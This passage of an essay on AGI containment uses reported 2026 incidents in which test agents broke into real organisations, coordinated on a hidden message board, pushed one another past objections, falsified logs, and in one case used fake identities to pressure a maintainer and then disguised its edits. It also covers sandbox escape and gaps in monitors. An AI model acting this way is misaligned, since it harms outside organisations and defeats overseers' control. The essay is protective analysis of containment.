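OpenAI combines refusals by the model with separate filters and later checks for abuse. In OpenAI's tests of tricks people use to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusals missed about one request in twelve, which the other layers would have to catch. For accounts that seem riskier, OpenAI makes the model refuse more and gives the monitors more context. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the company also controls access by restricting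 use and requiring legal attestations.

All of these checks look for misuse by the user. Suppose a chemist uses Mythos every day for a year and gradually comes to believe that safety rules for AI are pointless. If she never asks for anything forbidden, her account looks normal. Nobody recorded her opinions at the start, and the company will normally have deleted her early conversations after 30 days, so nobody can compare them with her later ones. The persuasion trials found effects that lasted for months.

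Keeping everything for ten years would make such a comparison possible, but it would seriously intrude on people who have agreed only to a check for misuse. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use identity data only to confirm who somebody is. That is a good promise to make to customers, but the laboratory would have to ask its ten readers to agree to much more.

The companies also monitor their models. OpenAI runs software that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. BOL News reports that Google monitors Argon in a similar way. In principle, this could help detect manipulation, because software can inspect a model's written reasoning but not a reader's thoughts. If the system wrote "she trusts me more when I mention her daughter", a monitor could stop the message before it reached her. But a system might manipulate people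 without writing down a plan, and honest advice can mislead them even when there is no plan to detect.

When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the proposed action before the task continues. This makes her the gatekeeper. She is probably working alone and wants the task finished, and much of what she knows about the action may come from the system that proposed it. In OpenAI's API, the task stops instead. A laboratory trying to contain a dangerous AGI would be safer if it also stopped the task, at least until someone outside the conversation had reviewed the action.

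### Signs of change in ordinary users

AI companies have studied some of the ways chatbots may affect people, mostly by examining large numbers of conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

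These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because a person may become manic for other reasons and then spend the night writing to a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that, with events this rare, small differences in method could change the results considerably. For example, suppose 700 out of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found all 700 but also flagged one in every thousand other users would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, so most of its flags would be wrong, as with the ten spies.

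*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, came closer to a follow-up programme. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and measured their loneliness, their contact with other people and their dependence on the chatbot. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end. Because participants chose how long to use it, this does not prove that the extra use caused the difference. However, the researchers also measured each person at the start, which gave them a baseline that a company doesn't get from searching its logs. They did not test whether people's views on AI or its safeguards had changed.

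Anthropic has studied more directly how Claude affects users' judgement. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to examine about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or a plan to act against their values. Examples include a chatbot confirming a conspiracy theory, declaring a user's partner "toxic", or writing an emotional message that the user sends unchanged.

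| What the conversation could distort | How often the potential was severe |
|---|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 conversation in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. If the laboratory's six chemists hold a total of 30 conversations a day, they would reach 1,300 in about nine weeks. Their rate might be lower, because the study found most of the problems in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. But it could be higher, because the laboratory cannot rule out that its system is trying to mislead the chemists, whereas nobody thinks Claude was trying to mislead the users in the study.

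The study is seriously limited for this purpose because it measured the potential for harm within a conversation and usually couldn't confirm what the person did or believed afterwards. Its sample came from one week of conversations on one company's consumer product. The researchers also found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not say why, because the model, its users and the topics they discussed had all changed during that time.

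The users' ratings are perhaps more worrying for the laboratory. People gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, and some of these users expressed regret. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. A follow-up interviewer who asks chemists whether the system misled them might therefore learn about messages they regret sending but miss false beliefs they still hold.

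### How far this is from containment

Much of this practice would be unsuitable for an AGI confined to a locked building. The companies sell their systems to as many customers as they can safely serve, and most of those customers may ask for as much text as they like. Customers pay partly for speed and length, which together made an AI more persuasive in the trials. A register of people exposed to these systems would have to include hundreds of millions of users.

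The companies would reply, quite fairly, that they have not built the system the laboratory is worried about. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by its 5.2 models in high-stakes situations as low. It also tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so this is a real improvement. But Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave outside tests.

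If a company decided that its next model needed full containment, it would already know how to verify identities, limit the number of users, record who reads what, and stop a training run. Follow-up monitoring would be harder to start, because it needs interviewers and a comparison group who have not been exposed to the model's output. If the next model had learned its habits of argument from the last one, the company would have trouble finding unexposed people on its staff, because its employees would have been reading similar arguments for years.

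## Recorded failures and what a larger one would look like

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests by their developers or by firms working for those developers. None of the models was an AGI, and none of the tests used containment as strict as the laboratory's locked building. But each model crossed a boundary it was supposed to respect, and in most cases the developer took weeks or months to find out.

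| Case (all 2026) | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | Time between | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | 16 July (OpenAI's part: 21 July) |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | 24 September |
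| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months | 18 September |
| Agents in UK government tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 3 days at most | By 12 August |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software, and should have had no access to the internet or contact with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

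In Dubach's timeline, Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the attack the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over.

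OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the gap they had found and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and the people leading the repair didn't realise the board had existed. By 8 July the agents had a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

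Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed the records of 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model had broken into a real organisation. Someone reading 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

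In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, and the agent got in anyway. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox and that the message took five more days to reach Australia's signals intelligence agency. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and the prime minister said the investigation would also look into that, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

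Google did not plan to tell the public. Irregular, the security firm that had run the tests for Google and was also Anthropic's partner, told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that Gemini had stopped itself each time, so the safety checks had worked and there was nothing to announce. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed the case after a newspaper report. Meta has disclosed a similar case, and Anthropic a fourth.

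Much of this became known because Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems. It made its announcement before OpenAI did. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, several of these cases might still be unknown.

### Nobody had to be persuaded

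These failures involved computer systems and badly configured tests. No one has reported a model talking a gatekeeper into letting it out. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines connected to the internet. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, so the models mostly treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise.

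The three Anthropic models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds the apparent improvement in newer models mildly encouraging, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Containment is supposed to work without the system's good behaviour, and a laboratory that relies on its system to stop when nothing blocks it still depends on that behaviour.

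The companies had also removed some of their other safeguards, because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities and trusted the test environment to contain them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also had software for monitoring the models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It believes the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

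Turchin warned in 2021 that the owners of a containment system might run more dangerous experiments because they have it, much as people may ride faster when they wear a helmet. He also noted that the Chernobyl reactor exploded while its operators were simulating an accident. The 2026 cases fit both warnings fairly well, and the laboratory's most serious failure will probably happen during a safety test.

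These cases do not show that persuasion is the smaller danger. In most of the tests, no person controlled access to what the model was looking for, so persuading someone would not have helped it. Investigators also found the cases through traces on computers, such as strange traffic or a stolen password, and persuasion may leave no such traces.

The OpenAI agents influenced each other. One agent's written reasoning objected to attacking a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. The closest the agents seem to have come to involving a person was when one proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but the proposal was rejected as social engineering.

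A laboratory that uses AI guards to watch its system should worry about the go-ahead message, since the guards may be as easy to hurry as that agent was. It should also worry about its records, because METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the logs of their own work, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained small falsified passages. Reading the 70,000 messages alone would take one person 29 working weeks at a minute each, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

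### The maintainer who refused

In the same month, an AI agent did try to manipulate a person. It happened during a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

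In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts), invented several online identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

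Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It had a difficult task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the permitted limits. A system therefore doesn't need a wish for freedom to start working on people. It only needs somebody to be in the way. The laboratory's chemists will be in the way whenever the system could score better by getting round them. (AISI is still unsure how far the agent took the whole thing for fiction, which matters for judging its motives but wouldn't have helped the maintainer.)

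The refusal is good news, but it is only one case. A method that works 95% of the time would still fail on its first try 5% of the time. The maintainer also had advantages that a chemist would lack. The approach came from strangers, the maintainer could read the code, and being suspicious of strangers' code is a large part of the job. The chemists would be dealing with a system they had come to trust. Nobody had screened the maintainer, so the case is no evidence of whether screening works.

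AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), security specialists similarly warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second approver would help, provided that the approvers know each other. Invented colleagues can make a bad idea look popular on the internet, but ten people who see each other every day in the same building would soon notice them, which is one of the few clear advantages of keeping the group small.

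### Lemoine and the campaign for GPT-4o

Blake Lemoine's position was much more like the chemist's. In the autumn of 2021 Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational model, for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient. He told Google's executives so in April 2022, and invited a lawyer to represent the model. In June, after Google had put him on paid leave, he went to the press and published his conversations with LaMDA. Google said the evidence did not support him, and dismissed him in July.

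An authorised reader sided with a system against his employer and passed its words on to a very large audience, within a year of first talking to it. LaMDA's fluent answers were enough to win him over, and many of his questions had invited it to talk about its feelings. Nothing suggests that it planned to recruit him. He did not release the model, and the case is no evidence that he would have.

Google found out because Lemoine told them. This supports the idea that people who sincerely change their minds will say so in a follow-up interview, at least if they expect to be listened to. But the case gives no useful rate, because many Google employees had talked to LaMDA and only Lemoine is known to have changed his mind and reported it. He was also an ordained priest, and said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist. Nobody had recorded his opinions before he first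 talked to LaMDA. Such a record might have shown how much the conversations changed them.

The campaign for GPT-4o had more effect, because OpenAI changed its plans. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, with almost no notice. Users protested, some of them describing the loss as a bereavement, and within days OpenAI gave the older model back to paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI retired the model in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

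In this case, people who had read a system's outputs helped keep it running for six months after its owner first tried to withdraw it. Customers' anger was reason enough for OpenAI's managers to keep the model running, even if it had no influence over the managers themselves. At 30 questions per working day, a six-month delay would allow nearly 4,000 more uses of the laboratory's system. In the repeated-use model with rising risk, containment would by then more likely than not have failed.

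Some of GPT-4o's users simply preferred its writing, or had built their work around it and resented losing it overnight, so the campaign doesn't show that they were deluded. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o tried to save itself, but it does suggest that training can make people attached to a model without anybody intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and said that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A laboratory that trained its system on the chemists' approval could make the same mistake. The patients whom its drugs had saved would be much more sympathetic campaigners than ChatGPT's customers, and harder to refuse.

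### Four hypothetical failures

None of these cases did lasting damage on a large scale. Turchin lists several forms a larger failure might take, including slow, non-obvious and high-speed failures, and the appearance of a dangerous system somewhere else. The four scenarios that follow are hypothetical, and in each the laboratory has properly screened all ten of its readers.

Turchin's example of a slow failure comes from the writer Stanisław Lem. An AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that the change will gradually lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. Containment designed to detect a sudden rebellion would miss this, and it would also miss a system that meant no harm and had overlooked the side effect.

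Suppose the laboratory's chemists ask the system which of thirty compounds to develop, and it names one that treats the disease but also slightly reduces fertility. The 3,000 patients in the main trial would normally have about 150 children in a year. If the drug prevents 4% of those births, there would be six fewer births in the trial, which nobody could tell from chance because a count of that size typically varies by about 12 in either direction. Some years later, 100,000 people take the drug. Now 200 of an expected 5,000 births are missing, nearly three times the usual variation for a count of that size.

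A health ministry statistician who has never heard of the system is best placed to notice the fall in births. Follow-up monitoring of the ten readers finds nothing, because none of them has changed her mind. The ministry can withdraw the drug and most patients may recover, but that won't bring back the births already lost. The laboratory's register could then show which other products began as answers from the same system, and somebody would have to test all of them again.

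A less obvious failure may involve advice that the system gives in good faith. Turchin imagines an AI that sincerely tells generals a first nuclear strike is worth the risk. A laboratory case would be less dramatic. Suppose the system spends eighteen months answering questions about how to organise the work, and most of its suggestions save time. Seven of the ten readers come to think that people are dying because of the two-week wait before acting on advice. The managers hear the same view from people they trust, and shorten the wait to two days. They then drop one of the interviews, and later let the system write longer answers.

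Each of these steps leaves a dated, signed record. In a project that is going well, a rule change is more likely to loosen something than to tighten it, because experience is a good reason to drop a pointless rule. If the two were equally likely and the laboratory changed twelve rules in a year, all twelve changes would loosen something by chance once in 4,096 years. The real odds in such a project are higher. Unexposed reviewers could see the pattern and compare the readers' opinions with the baseline.

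During the first year, a manager can restore the old rules with a memo. This gets harder later, because the people who objected have left or stopped objecting, and the new staff have never worked under those rules. The system may never escape, but it would in effect be running the laboratory, even with the doors still locked every night.

A fast failure would leave no time to exchange memos. Turchin describes a contained system that suddenly becomes much more capable without new hardware or code changes, perhaps because it has found a better way to analyse data. Suppose this happens at two in the morning on a Saturday, during a long calculation. The answers improve sharply, the computer's activity changes, and an alarm wakes an engineer who has had eleven false alarms since spring.

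Only software and that engineer can see the signs. Screening matters a little, since a careful engineer may act faster, and follow-up monitoring doesn't matter at all. The best protection is a rule that takes the decision away from a tired person. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced such a rule for its most severe alerts, which says staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been a great improvement in July. But for a system as fast as the one Vinge imagined, 30 minutes equals 57 years, so the power would have to be cut before anyone investigated the alarm.

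If the alarm goes off in time, the laboratory loses a weekend's work and learns something valuable. If a copy of the AI has already escaped, the damage may be irreversible. Turchin contrasts this with a reactor accident, where contamination thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI can gather more resources as it spreads. The recorded cases were milder. The agents' attack on Hugging Face took only two or three days, and their developer took nine days to find out, but there was nothing to recapture because the agents had been trying to pass a test and their runs ended.

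In the last scenario, the laboratory's own containment never fails. One of its six chemists gets tired of one-word answers and moves to a rival company, where she can talk to a similar system all day. She takes no documents, has a clean record and has every right to leave. The rival doesn't keep a register, hold interviews or impose a waiting period, and it brings out three drugs in the time the laboratory needs for one. Turchin argues that boxing gives less careful projects an advantage, because a boxed system can't be used to get ahead of them or stop them.

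The signs would be public but hard to interpret: a run of surprising products, staff moving in one direction, perhaps an intrusion that nobody can attribute. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent, and for five days the public did not know whose agent it was. The laboratory might be the first to recognise the style of the rival system's work, since its own staff have been reading something similar for years. It could warn a regulator or the rival's directors, but it could not shut down another company's computer, so whether anything could still be reversed would depend on people it had never screened.
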